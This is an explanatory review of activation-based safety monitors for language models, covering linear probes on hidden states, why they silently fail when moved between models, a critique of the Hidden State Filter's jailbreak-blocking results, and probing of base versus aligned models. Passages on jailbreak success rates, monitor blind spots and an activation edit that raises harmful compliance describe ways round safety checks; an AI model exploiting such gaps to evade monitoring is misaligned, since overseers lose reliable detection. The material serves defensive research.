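# Safety detectors built on one aligned language model: the cost of retraining them and the limits of their transfer

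## How a detector reads a model's internal states, and why it is tied to that model

An activation-based safety detector is a small classifier that judges whether a request to a large language model is harmful, using the numbers the model computes while processing the request rather than the request's words. The more familiar alternative is a text guard, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a separate classifier that reads the prompt or response as text. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that an activation-based detector costs less to run than a text guard and adds little delay, but that a text guard moves more easily between models because it doesn't use their internal states. An activation-based detector is tied to the model its developers trained it on. After a change of model, it may keep working or may fail with no outward sign.

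Researchers first trained such classifiers on finished models to find out what information the internal numbers held, and at what depth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how the classifiers were then used to monitor live for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) report that some developers now run these monitors in products open to the public. They add that a new model may require collecting labelled data on it, choosing a layer again, and training and validating a new classifier.

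### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step at layer *l* for token *i* as

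*h*ᵢ(*l*) = *h*ᵢ(*l* − 1) + *a*ᵢ(*l*) + *f*ᵢ(*l*)

Here *a* is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and *f* is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds these outputs to a running sum. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

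The hidden state, or activation, is the vector *h* at a given layer for a given token. Nobody assigns a meaning to its individual numbers. Its length is the model's width, which is 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

A prompt of thirty tokens produces thirty such vectors at every layer, but a simple detector needs only one. Tsatsos averages the vectors of the last eight tokens, and Duan uses only the last token's vector. The Hidden State Filter, which *HSF* (2024) introduced, concatenates the last few tokens' vectors from the final layer. The choice becomes part of the detector, and there is no reason to expect a detector built for one kind of vector to work on another.

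A base model, fresh from pretraining, has learned only to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Alignment training trains the same weights further, usually in several stages, until the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example conversations; preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers with the better one marked; reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model itself generates. A few model families have public checkpoints from the intermediate stages. OLMo-2, for example, has separate checkpoints for the base model, the SFT stage, the DPO stage and the final chat model, so a researcher can test one detector on all of them. Chat models also take input in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens around the user's message, and these markers change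 the hidden states too.

### Fitting a probe and setting its threshold

The classifier is a probe, and the simplest kind is linear. It computes

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

The dot product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant offset. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the language model has billions. In practice, each coordinate of *h* is first standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate the sum.

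Fitting the probe requires labelled prompts, with *y* = +1 for harmful and *y* = −1 for benign. The logistic loss for one prompt is log(1 + e^(−*ys*)). A harmful prompt with a score of 3 contributes about 0.05 to the loss, one with a score of 0 contributes 0.69, and one with a score of −3 contributes 3.05, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. An optimiser adjusts *w* and *b* to make the total small. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) minimises ½‖*w*‖² + *C*·(sum of the losses), where the first term discourages large weights and *C* sets the balance. Shire and Kim fit each probe on 3,200 prompts and use another 800 to choose *C* and the layer. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

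The score depends only on how far *h* lies along the direction of *w*. A hidden state can move any distance at right angles to *w* without changing the score, which is why some changes to a model do not affect a probe while others make it useless.

The detector flags a prompt when *s* reaches a threshold *T*. Tsatsos uses the default of zero, where the fitted probability of harm is one half. Shire and Kim instead set *T* so that at most 1% of benign prompts held out from the fitting reach it. With 1,000 such prompts, *T* is near the tenth-highest score. This method needs no harmful prompts, and it controls the false-alarm rate, which operators usually care about first because most traffic is benign and every false alarm obstructs an ordinary user.

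### What the metrics measure

Suppose a probe gives ten benign prompts the scores −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0 and 2, and five harmful prompts the scores 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the threshold *T* is 2, one of the ten benign prompts reaches it, so the false-positive rate is 10%. Four of the five harmful prompts reach it, so the true-positive rate is 80%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on *T*. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all but one (the harmful prompt at 1 and the benign prompt at 2), so AUROC is 49/50, or 0.98.

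Now let a change in the model add the same constant to every score while *T* stays at 2.

| Added to every score | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 10% | 80% |
| +3 | 0.98 | 30% | 100% |
| −3 | 0.98 | 0% | 40% |

Adding three points to every score does not change AUROC, because a harmful prompt that outscored a benign one still does. The same holds for any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as multiplying them all by the same positive number; *proxymate* (2026) gives a short proof. But adding three points makes the detector stop three times as many benign users as before, and subtracting three makes it let through three of the five harmful requests. An evaluator who checks only AUROC would miss both changes.

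### Two models with perpendicular axes

Using a probe on an entirely different model can cause worse problems than a shift in scores. In a simple example, two models, A and B, have hidden states of two numbers each, and both process the same four prompts. A's probe has *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0.

| Prompt | State in A | State in B | A's probe on A | A's probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 |
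| Benign 2 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Harmful 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Harmful 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

Both models separate harmful prompts from benign ones perfectly, but A does so along the first coordinate and B along the second. When applied to B, A's probe therefore measures something unrelated to harm. It gives the benign and the harmful prompts the same two scores, so its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them. A probe fitted on B would have *w* = (0, 1) and make no mistakes.

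B's states here are A's states rotated by 90 degrees. Smaller rotations do less damage, and the states can rotate a good deal before the detector's ranking gets visibly worse. Tsatsos shows mathematically that, for two round, equally spread clouds of points, a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes. If the correct probe has an AUROC of 0.96, one that is 30 degrees off has about 0.94, one 60 degrees off about 0.81, and one 90 degrees off 0.5.

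A model's output does not determine which axes it uses internally. *QuaRot* (2024) sets out a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues under which one can rotate a transformer's hidden states and adjust its weights to match, with no change in the output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this works for a block that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by W_out. If the block receives the rotated input Q*x*, W_in is replaced by W_in·Qᵀ and W_out by Q·W_out. The factor Qᵀ undoes the rotation before the nonlinear step, and Q restores it afterwards. Normalising a rotated vector must also give the same result as rotating a normalised one. This holds when normalisation only divides a vector by its size, but the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it does not hold there for an arbitrary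 rotation. Two models can therefore give identical answers to every question even though a perfect detector for one is useless on the other.

Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models of the same width give the same output scores on every input, and neither has redundant dimensions at the readout, then one invertible linear map (plus a constant shift, if the readout has offsets) carries the final hidden states of one onto those of the other. A probe trained on the first model therefore always has a counterpart on the second that gives every prompt the same score. If the map is a rotation Q and the probe's direction is *w*, the counterpart's direction is Q*w*. Converting the probe this way requires knowing the map. The exact result also covers only the last layer and only models whose outputs agree completely, which those of separately trained models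 never do, although Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version.

The evidence for real models is patchier. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of their hidden states, but its largest experiment used a model with 70 million parameters. Across large model families, the raw directions are almost unrelated. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports cosine similarities below 0.02 in absolute value between the probe weights of Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models, about what two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give.

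Often a probe cannot be applied to another model at all, because the models' hidden states differ in size. A probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 weights and a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the product *w*·*h* is undefined. Models also differ in depth, and layer 18 of one may not perform the same function as layer 18 of another.

A detector has a better chance of transferring between models descended from the same weights. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the parent, so the two models initially have identical hidden states. Shire and Kim checked this on a Mistral model before training LoRA adapters (small add-on weight matrices). At step zero, the adapted model reproduced the original's activations bit for bit at all 17 layers they examined. Training then moves the coordinates away from this shared starting point. The distance varies with the training, so researchers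 have to measure whether the old *w* still points the right way.

### Three ways a moved detector can fail

A frozen detector, whose weights and threshold stay unchanged, can fail on a new model because the coordinates differ, as with A and B. The new model still encodes the information, but along a different direction from the one the probe measures. Neither changing *T* nor adjusting the scores afterwards helps, because the scores no longer rank harmful prompts above benign ones. A translation between the two models does help. Duan's method, realignment, runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a matrix that maps each new hidden state to its old counterpart, and gives the mapped state to the original probe. This requires no labels, but it does require access to the old model or its stored activations.

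Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by the angles between its hidden state and those of 300 or 600 fixed anchor prompts. They train the probe on these angles, so they don't need to fit a translation. Rotating a whole space leaves every angle in it unchanged, so A and B in the example above would produce identical descriptions. The number of angles depends on the number of anchors, not the model's width, so models of different widths also get descriptions of the same length. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works. The remaining option is to fit a new probe on the new model with labelled prompts.

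The scores can also shift relative to the threshold while *w* still points the right way. AUROC then stays high, but the false-positive rate rises above or falls below its target. An operator can easily correct this by running a set of benign prompts through the new model and resetting *T*. In the numerical example, where every score rose by three, the highest of the ten benign scores is now 5, and setting *T* to 5 restores the original rates of 10% and 80%. An operator who has realigned a detector should also reset the threshold, because Shire and Kim found that realignment can preserve the ranking and still leave the false-positive rate well off its target.

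The third possibility is that the new model represents the distinction weakly or not at all. A base model that has never learned to refuse might conceivably not clearly represent whether a request is harmful, and heavy retraining might weaken a representation that once existed. Neither translating the hidden states nor changing the threshold can recover information that is absent. The remaining options are to read a different layer, use a nonlinear probe, train the language model further, or use a text guard, which doesn't depend on the hidden states.

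Mismatched coordinates and a missing signal both produce a low AUROC for the moved detector. Fitting a new probe on the new model with the same labelled prompts helps tell them apart. Tsatsos treats this probe's score as the ceiling for any transfer at that layer, and Duan uses the same comparison to distinguish a signal that has drifted from one that has been erased. If the new probe does well where the old one failed, mismatched coordinates caused the failure. Bakker and Louizos report such cases, in which transfer fails although the property remains easy to read in the target model. A poor result for the new probe is weaker evidence that the signal is missing, since a linear probe at one layer can miss information that is spread over several layers or encoded nonlinearly.

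### Labels for requests and labels for behaviour

The work needed for that test, and for any retraining, depends on what the labels describe. A prompt-harm label describes the request, so it holds whichever model receives the prompt. For example, XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, labels a question about killing a Python process as safe and one about killing a person as unsafe. Refitting a detector on a new model therefore means running the old prompts through that model, recording its hidden states and solving the small optimisation again.

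A behaviour label describes how one particular model responded to a request. In one experiment, Bakker and Louizos had six models each respond to 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, and used Llama-Guard-3-8B to label each prompt-response pair safe or unsafe. This required generating and judging 12,000 responses, and a seventh model would add another 2,000. Labelling only the prompts for harm would have required 2,000 judgements, regardless of the number of models. Using a guard model as the judge saves human labour, but the probe also learns the guard's mistakes.

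A detector's name does not always show which kind of label it uses. Duan's "refusal-compliance" monitor uses XSTest's safe and unsafe labels, so strictly speaking it detects requests that a model should refuse, not whether the model will refuse them. The difference is easy to overlook in a well-aligned model, because the harmful requests and the ones it refuses are largely the same.

Harmfulness and refusal are separable inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares hidden states at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the last template token after the instruction, they cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse, and the two groupings do not always agree. Removing those template tokens lowered the refusal rate of Llama-2-Chat-7B from 100% to 85.3%. A probe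 trained on prompt-harm labels but placed at the later position may therefore learn mostly the refusal signal, which works just as well on the model that supplied the training data. The same probe could lose accuracy on a model that refuses less, even if that model distinguishes harmful requests just as sharply.

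## The Hidden State Filter: a detector its authors retrain for every model

The Hidden State Filter blocks harmful requests by classifying a model's hidden states before the model starts to answer. Cheng Qian and three colleagues at Beihang University posted the paper, *HSF*, online at the end of August 2024 and revised it in June 2025, the year it appeared in the companion proceedings of the ACM Web Conference. They write that the filter "does not generalize across different models", and they train a separate one for each of Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They name the need to retrain as the filter's main limitation.

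All three models are from 2023, so the results are dated. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) use Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, test their probes on datasets left out of training, and describe production monitors that combine the hidden states of many tokens. They still fit separate probes for each model.

### From a query to a refusal

Qian and colleagues start with 6,000 harmful queries, 3,000 from each of two public safety datasets, and 6,000 benign ones from Dolly, a set of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. They expect any aligned model to reject the harmful queries, so they use prompt-harm labels and the same 12,000 queries for every model.

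The language model processes each query once, inside the model's chat template, and the filter keeps the final layer's vectors for the last *k* tokens. The authors try every *k* from 1 to 8, because even a very short query is at least eight tokens long in Llama-2's template.

They then join the *k* vectors end to end, with a vector of zeros between neighbours. For a model of width *n*, the *k* vectors and the *k* − 1 vectors of zeros contain (2*k* − 1) × *n* numbers. Llama-2-7B-chat has a width of 4,096, and the authors use *k* = 7 for it, so the classifier's input has 13 × 4,096 = 53,248 numbers. Of these, 28,672 come from the model and 24,576 are always zero.

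The zeros are meant to help the classifier tell one token from the next, but they can't do so if the classifier begins by multiplying its inputs by weights, because a weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the score. The classifier can already tell the tokens apart, since each one has its own block of weights. The formula in *HSF* provides only *n* × *k* weights, which leaves none for the zeros.

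The type of classifier is also unclear. The text calls it a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with at least one intermediate layer of nonlinear units. But the formula is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the surrounding text describes fitting a logistic regression. A linear classifier on seven vectors has 28,673 parameters. A perceptron with 100 intermediate units would have about 5.3 million if it also had weights for the zeros. Both are tiny compared with a model with seven billion parameters, and both are tied to one model's coordinates because they compute weighted sums of them.

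Training minimises the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy. The function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the raw score *s* into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1.

The filter stops the model and returns a refusal whenever the harmfulness score exceeds 0.5, which is the same as a raw score above zero. The authors fix this threshold in advance and do not adjust it on benign traffic. The model must process the whole prompt before the filter can act, because the final layer's hidden states do not exist until then, so the authors' description of the filter as acting before inference is not strictly accurate. A blocked request therefore requires one pass over the prompt but no generated answer. An allowed request needs that pass anyway, so the filter adds only the small amount of computation used by the classifier.

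### Attack success on three models

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Qian and colleagues tested six types of jailbreak, each built from 100 harmful queries, and two sets of plain harmful requests. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B to classify the models' responses, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts that led to an unsafe response. The ranges below run from the least to the most successful attack type or request set.

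| Model | Jailbreaks, no filter | Jailbreaks, with filter | Plain requests, no filter | Plain requests, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0–44% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 29–100% | 0–10% | 51–60% | 1–5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 56–98% | 0–8% | 77–82% | 0–1% |

On each model, the filter cut the success rate of four of the six attack types to zero. The other two succeeded 1% of the time on Llama-2, 4% and 8% on Mistral, and 7% and 10% on Vicuna. With only 100 prompts per type, the true rate for an attack that scored zero could still be as high as about 3%.

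The filter's advantage over other defences is clearest on Mistral. On Llama-2, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly kept the success rate of every attack type at 4% or less. With the same reminder on Mistral, one type still succeeded 92% of the time. The reminder can be added to any model's prompt without training, but how well it works depends heavily on the model.

These success rates don't measure how often the filter blocks ordinary users, and a filter that blocked every prompt would score zero throughout. *HSF* claims a low false-positive rate in its introduction but reports only AUC (the same measure as AUROC), which lies between 0.9986 and 0.9999. Even an AUC this high doesn't determine how many benign prompts score above 0.5.

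An AUC this close to 1 may also mean that the two sets of prompts differ in more than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined this approach and cited the Hidden State Filter as an example. They trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer state in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% in every case on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, but it fell sharply on unseen datasets. One classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on familiar data but recognised only 41.7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases, without using hidden states, scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data.

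Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the prompts' harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama-3.1-8B classifier correctly passed only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same innocent content, the classifier passed 96%. It had apparently learned how harmful datasets phrase their requests. Classifiers of this kind also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

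They did not rerun the Hidden State Filter, and its results are better than theirs in one respect. Qian and colleagues do not list AdvBench among their training datasets, yet their filter cut the success of plain AdvBench requests on Mistral from 77% to zero, so it does recognise harmful requests from an unfamiliar source. It remains unclear how it treats unfamiliar benign requests. All of its benign training queries come from Dolly, and it may have learned to flag whatever doesn't read like Dolly. Qian and colleagues knew of this risk, because for a separate visual comparison they had GPT-3.5 write benign counterparts of similar length to 100 harmful queries, but they did not match the 12,000 training queries in this way.

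### What changed from model to model

To move the filter to Mistral, Qian and colleagues added training data as well as running the same program on new hidden states. They call Mistral "poorly aligned", although elsewhere in the paper they list it among the models with extensive safety training. They drew another 750 queries from the harmful and benign sets, placed them in jailbreak templates, and added them to the training data. Including benign queries presumably stops the classifier from treating every template as harmful.

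Adding the extra examples cut the success rate of one attack type against the Mistral filter from 93% to 0%, and that of a different type against the Vicuna filter from 68% to 7%. A developer who reused the Llama-2 training set unchanged could therefore have built a filter that missed nearly every attack of one type, and would have found out only by running such attacks. The paper does not specify whether the templates used in training also occur in the test prompts. If they do, the low success rates partly reflect the classifier's training on the same templates.

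The number of tokens, *k*, also had to change. The table shows AUC and attack success for each *k*. Attack types A and B are the most sensitive to *k*.

| *k* | Mistral: AUC | Mistral: type A | Llama-2: AUC | Llama-2: type A | Llama-2: type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 3% | 0.9999 | 23% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.9986 | 12% | 0.9994 | 21% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 8% | 0.9994 | 23% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.9991 | 17% | 0.9998 | 21% | 3% |
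| 5 | 0.9990 | 66% | 0.9999 | 21% | 58% |
| 6 | 0.9992 | 64% | 0.9997 | 29% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.9997 | 62% | 0.9999 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.9988 | 66% | 0.9997 | 31% | 66% |

On Mistral, type A succeeded 8% of the time at *k* = 3 and 62% at *k* = 7, the value that worked best for Llama-2. This failure was not visible in the AUC, which at *k* = 7 was 0.9997, the second-highest among the eight values of *k*. Mistral's best value also transferred poorly to Llama-2, where type A succeeded 23% of the time and type B 12%.

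Qian and colleagues attribute the good results at *k* = 4 to the chat template, which makes the last four tokens of every input identical. That fits Llama-2, where *k* = 4 has the second-lowest success rate on average, but it doesn't explain why *k* = 7 does better still or why *k* = 3 is best on Mistral. The template does give a reason to expect the best *k* to vary between models. If it ends in four fixed tokens, a filter with *k* = 3 reads only template tokens, while one with *k* = 7 also reads the last three tokens of the user's message. On a model with a longer or shorter template, the same *k* covers a different mix of template and message tokens.

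The Llama-2 result at *k* = 7 also looks fragile. The input at *k* = 8 is the *k* = 7 input plus one more vector, so the larger classifier could match the smaller one by giving the extra vector no weight. Instead, type B went from 0% to 66%. This jump suggests chance differences between training runs more than an effect of the eighth token. The authors give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a second filter trained at *k* = 7 would do as well.

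The paper's main results are those of the best settings of *k*. The Mistral figures are identical to the row for *k* = 3, and the Llama-2 figures to the row for *k* = 7. Averaged over the six attack types, these rows have the lowest success rates of the eight, at 2% for Mistral and 0.3% for Llama-2. Every other setting on Llama-2 averages between 4.7% and 16.5%. The authors describe no separate set of attacks for choosing *k*.

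The authors might have chosen *k* by AUC instead. On Mistral that would have led to *k* = 3, which has the highest AUC. But on Llama-2, AUC could not have singled out *k* = 7, because *k* = 1, 5 and 7 have the same AUC to four decimal places. The average success rates at 1 and 5 are 15.5% and 13.5%. Most likely the authors chose *k* on the same attacks they reported, which makes the headline figures a best case. Choosing *k* on three attack types and reporting results on the other three would have given a fairer estimate of how well a retrained filter handles new attacks.

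The Llama-2 columns also show Type B succeeding more often with the filter at *k* = 8 (66%) than with no defence (44%). A filter that only blocks prompts cannot raise the success rate if the prompts and the model's responses stay the same. SPD, another trained detector in the comparison, shows the same pattern. Two attack types succeed 100% of the time against it, but only 38% and 44% of the time on undefended Llama-2. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The authors may have counted every prompt that got past a trained detector as a success, whether or not the model then complied. If so, the filter's zeros are sound, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to it at other settings.

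### The stated limitations

*HSF* states in its short, one-paragraph limitations section that the filter needs retraining for each new model and suits only models with similar alignment training. It adds that retraining takes relatively little computing and leaves the model's architecture unchanged.

The authors report no experiment in which they applied a filter trained on one model to another. They could have done so without training anything new, because all three models have a width of 4,096, so a filter for one accepts inputs from the others at the same *k*. A filter moved between Llama-2 and Mistral would probably fail, because different companies trained the two models separately and their coordinates have no reason to match. A filter moved between Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5 would have had a better chance, because both descend from the same Llama 2 base model, and that pair may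 not have needed two filters.

The paragraph also treats the need for retraining and the reliance on alignment as a single "dependency", but retraining can only correct mismatched coordinates and doesn't help when the signal is missing. The authors' evidence that the filter relies on alignment is a visual comparison of three aligned models with an uncensored one. They did not train a filter for the uncensored model.

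Their own Mistral results count against a strict reading of the claim. Mistral complied with 77% of the plain AdvBench requests, yet a filter trained on its hidden states stopped them all. The hidden states for these requests evidently differed from those for the benign training queries even when the model didn't refuse. The filter may have detected harmfulness or, as Wang and colleagues would suspect, the style of the dataset.

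Defences that rely directly on a model's tendency to refuse may be more sensitive to weak alignment. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, repeated tests from Llama-3 on the less aligned Vicuna-13B. Gradient Cuff, which detects attacks through the monitored model's refusals, lost the advantage it had shown against one multi-turn attack, while GuardReasoner, a text guard, stayed effective. After retraining, the Hidden State Filter kept attack success to 10% or less on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The comparison is loose because the attacks and model sizes differ, but it is consistent with a trained classifier finding information that the model doesn't act on.

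Qian and colleagues give no training time or hardware for the filter. Their claim that the computing needed is "relatively low" is plausible, since retraining fits only a small classifier and leaves the language model's weights alone. But "relatively low" needs a comparison, and none of the seven rival defences in their tests fine-tunes the language model or changes its architecture. The claim also leaves out the work of adding jailbreak examples, searching for *k*, and building attacks to test the new filter.

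### A portable design with weights that stay behind

The paper's introduction, which mentions "easy integration into various LLM architectures with minimal configuration", sounds more optimistic than its limitations section. The two sections are compatible if the introduction refers to the filter's design and the limitations section refers to its trained weights.

The design can be applied to other models of this kind because they all have a final layer that produces one vector per token. The same program can collect those vectors, join them, train a classifier on them and block requests that score above a threshold. It can also reuse the 12,000 labelled queries.

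The trained weights, however, are specific to one model, because each weight applies to a particular coordinate at a particular token position in that model. A filter trained on Llama-2 would still return a score for every prompt if it were run on Mistral, and the software would not report an error.

The claim of "minimal configuration" is harder to defend, even for the design. For Mistral, the authors changed the number of tokens, *k*, from the Llama-2 setting and added jailbreak examples to the training data. On Mistral, the wrong *k* let through about six in ten attacks of one type, and leaving out the added examples let through more than nine in ten attacks of another type.

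## Whether the signal comes from alignment training

The claim that the Hidden State Filter suits only models with similar alignment training can mean two things. A model without alignment training might have no usable signal in its hidden states, so nobody could build such a detector for it. Or a detector built for one aligned model might fail on another aligned by a different method. Qian and colleagues' only evidence is a plot, which supports only the first reading.

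### Three aligned models and an uncensored one

The plot uses 100 AdvBench queries and 100 benign counterparts written by GPT-3.5. The AdvBench queries average 15 tokens and the benign ones 17, so length does little to distinguish them. Qian and colleagues ran all 200 through Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-v1.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, and kept the final layer's hidden state for the last token.

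Qian and colleagues then reduced each hidden state to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining spread. In the three aligned models, a straight line through the plot separates harmful queries from benign ones. They saw no such separation in WizardLM-30B-Uncensored and concluded that the ability to tell the queries apart develops during alignment.

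Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels. It keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and these may not track harmfulness. Suppose a hidden state had three coordinates. The first varies with the prompt's topic, with a standard deviation of 10, and the second with its phrasing, with a standard deviation of 8. The third is close to +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each value. The variances are 100, 64 and about 1, so a two-dimensional plot would drop the third coordinate and show harmful and benign prompts mixed together. A linear probe using only that coordinate would still classify almost every prompt correctly.

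Safety-related directions in real models can be hidden in the same way. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the direction that controls refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies in the lowest tenth by variance. A plot of the two largest components could miss that direction even in an aligned model.

The choice of layer also favours the aligned models. The final hidden state of the last token determines the first word of the response. A model that refuses harmful requests starts its response differently for harmful and harmless prompts, so its final states should differ too. An uncensored model starts to answer both, so its final states may look alike even if earlier layers distinguished the prompts clearly.

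WizardLM-30B-Uncensored also has about four times as many parameters as the other models and comes from a different family, so the lack of separation could have causes unrelated to alignment. A fairer test would compare a model with its own base version and fit a supervised probe at several layers. It would have to score the probe on held-out prompts, because a linear classifier with thousands of weights can separate 200 training points under almost any labelling.

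### Classifiers fitted to base models

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already run much of that test in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They used base and chat models from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer they trained two simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state: a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and a neural network with 100 intermediate units. They sampled 500 prompts and held back 30% for testing. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones.

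The classifiers' accuracy was near chance on the token embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer, and passed 95% a few layers later. They did about as well on base models as on aligned ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to distinguish harmful from normal requests during pretraining.

They give exact figures only for a harder task on the chat models, in which the classifier must distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and normal requests. Guessing would score about 33%. The table shows the support vector machine's accuracy for four of the models.

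| Model | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 31.3% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.3% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 31.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 90.2% | 97.1% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 31.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Such high accuracy so early in the network suggests that the classifiers may rely on fairly superficial features. People compiled the harmful prompts for benchmarks while language models wrote the normal ones, so the two sets probably differ in style as well as content. Wang and colleagues found this problem in similar classifiers. Zhou and colleagues argue that chance accuracy on the embeddings rules out overfitting. But the last token's embedding contains nothing about the earlier tokens, and in a chat template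 the last token is the same for every prompt, so accuracy on the embeddings would be at chance whether the classifiers in later layers detected harmfulness or style.

The evidence for "ethical concepts" in base models is therefore weaker than the accuracies suggest. The comparison between base and chat models is more reliable, because both received the same prompts and any difference in style helped the classifiers equally. A detector of this kind does not need an aligned model.

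Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, reach the same result on newer models. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families (1 to 27 billion parameters) with their instruction-tuned versions. They fitted linear probes to the two vectors that each layer adds to the running sum *h*, the attention output and the feed-forward output, rather than to *h* itself. Averaged over layers, AUROC was not systematically higher after alignment training for either vector. The attention output gave the better probe in all 36 models, and its advantage was largest in the early layers.

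### What alignment training adds

If base models already distinguish the prompts, alignment training must change how the model uses that distinction. Zhou and colleagues looked for that change with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7B-chat, normal requests produced words with a positive tone from about layer 16 to layer 24, and then the opening words of an answer. Harmful requests produced negative words and then a refusal. The base model tended towards the same formatting words for both kinds of request.

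One experiment tested whether refusal depends on these middle layers by replacing the last token's state at layer 23 with an average from harmless requests, just before the model produced its first word. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama-2-7B-chat. The edit removes information about harm along with any tendency to refuse, so the results are better evidence of where refusal can be interrupted than of how the model computes it.

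Weng and colleagues measured the link with numbers. They applied the output matrix to a hidden state and calculated

*R*(*h*) = log(total probability of refusal words ÷ total probability of compliance words)

An *R* of 2 means that refusal words are e² (about 7.4) times as likely as compliance words. The change in *R* when a layer adds its output measures how far that output pushes the model towards refusal. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones leaves the push that is specific to harmful prompts.

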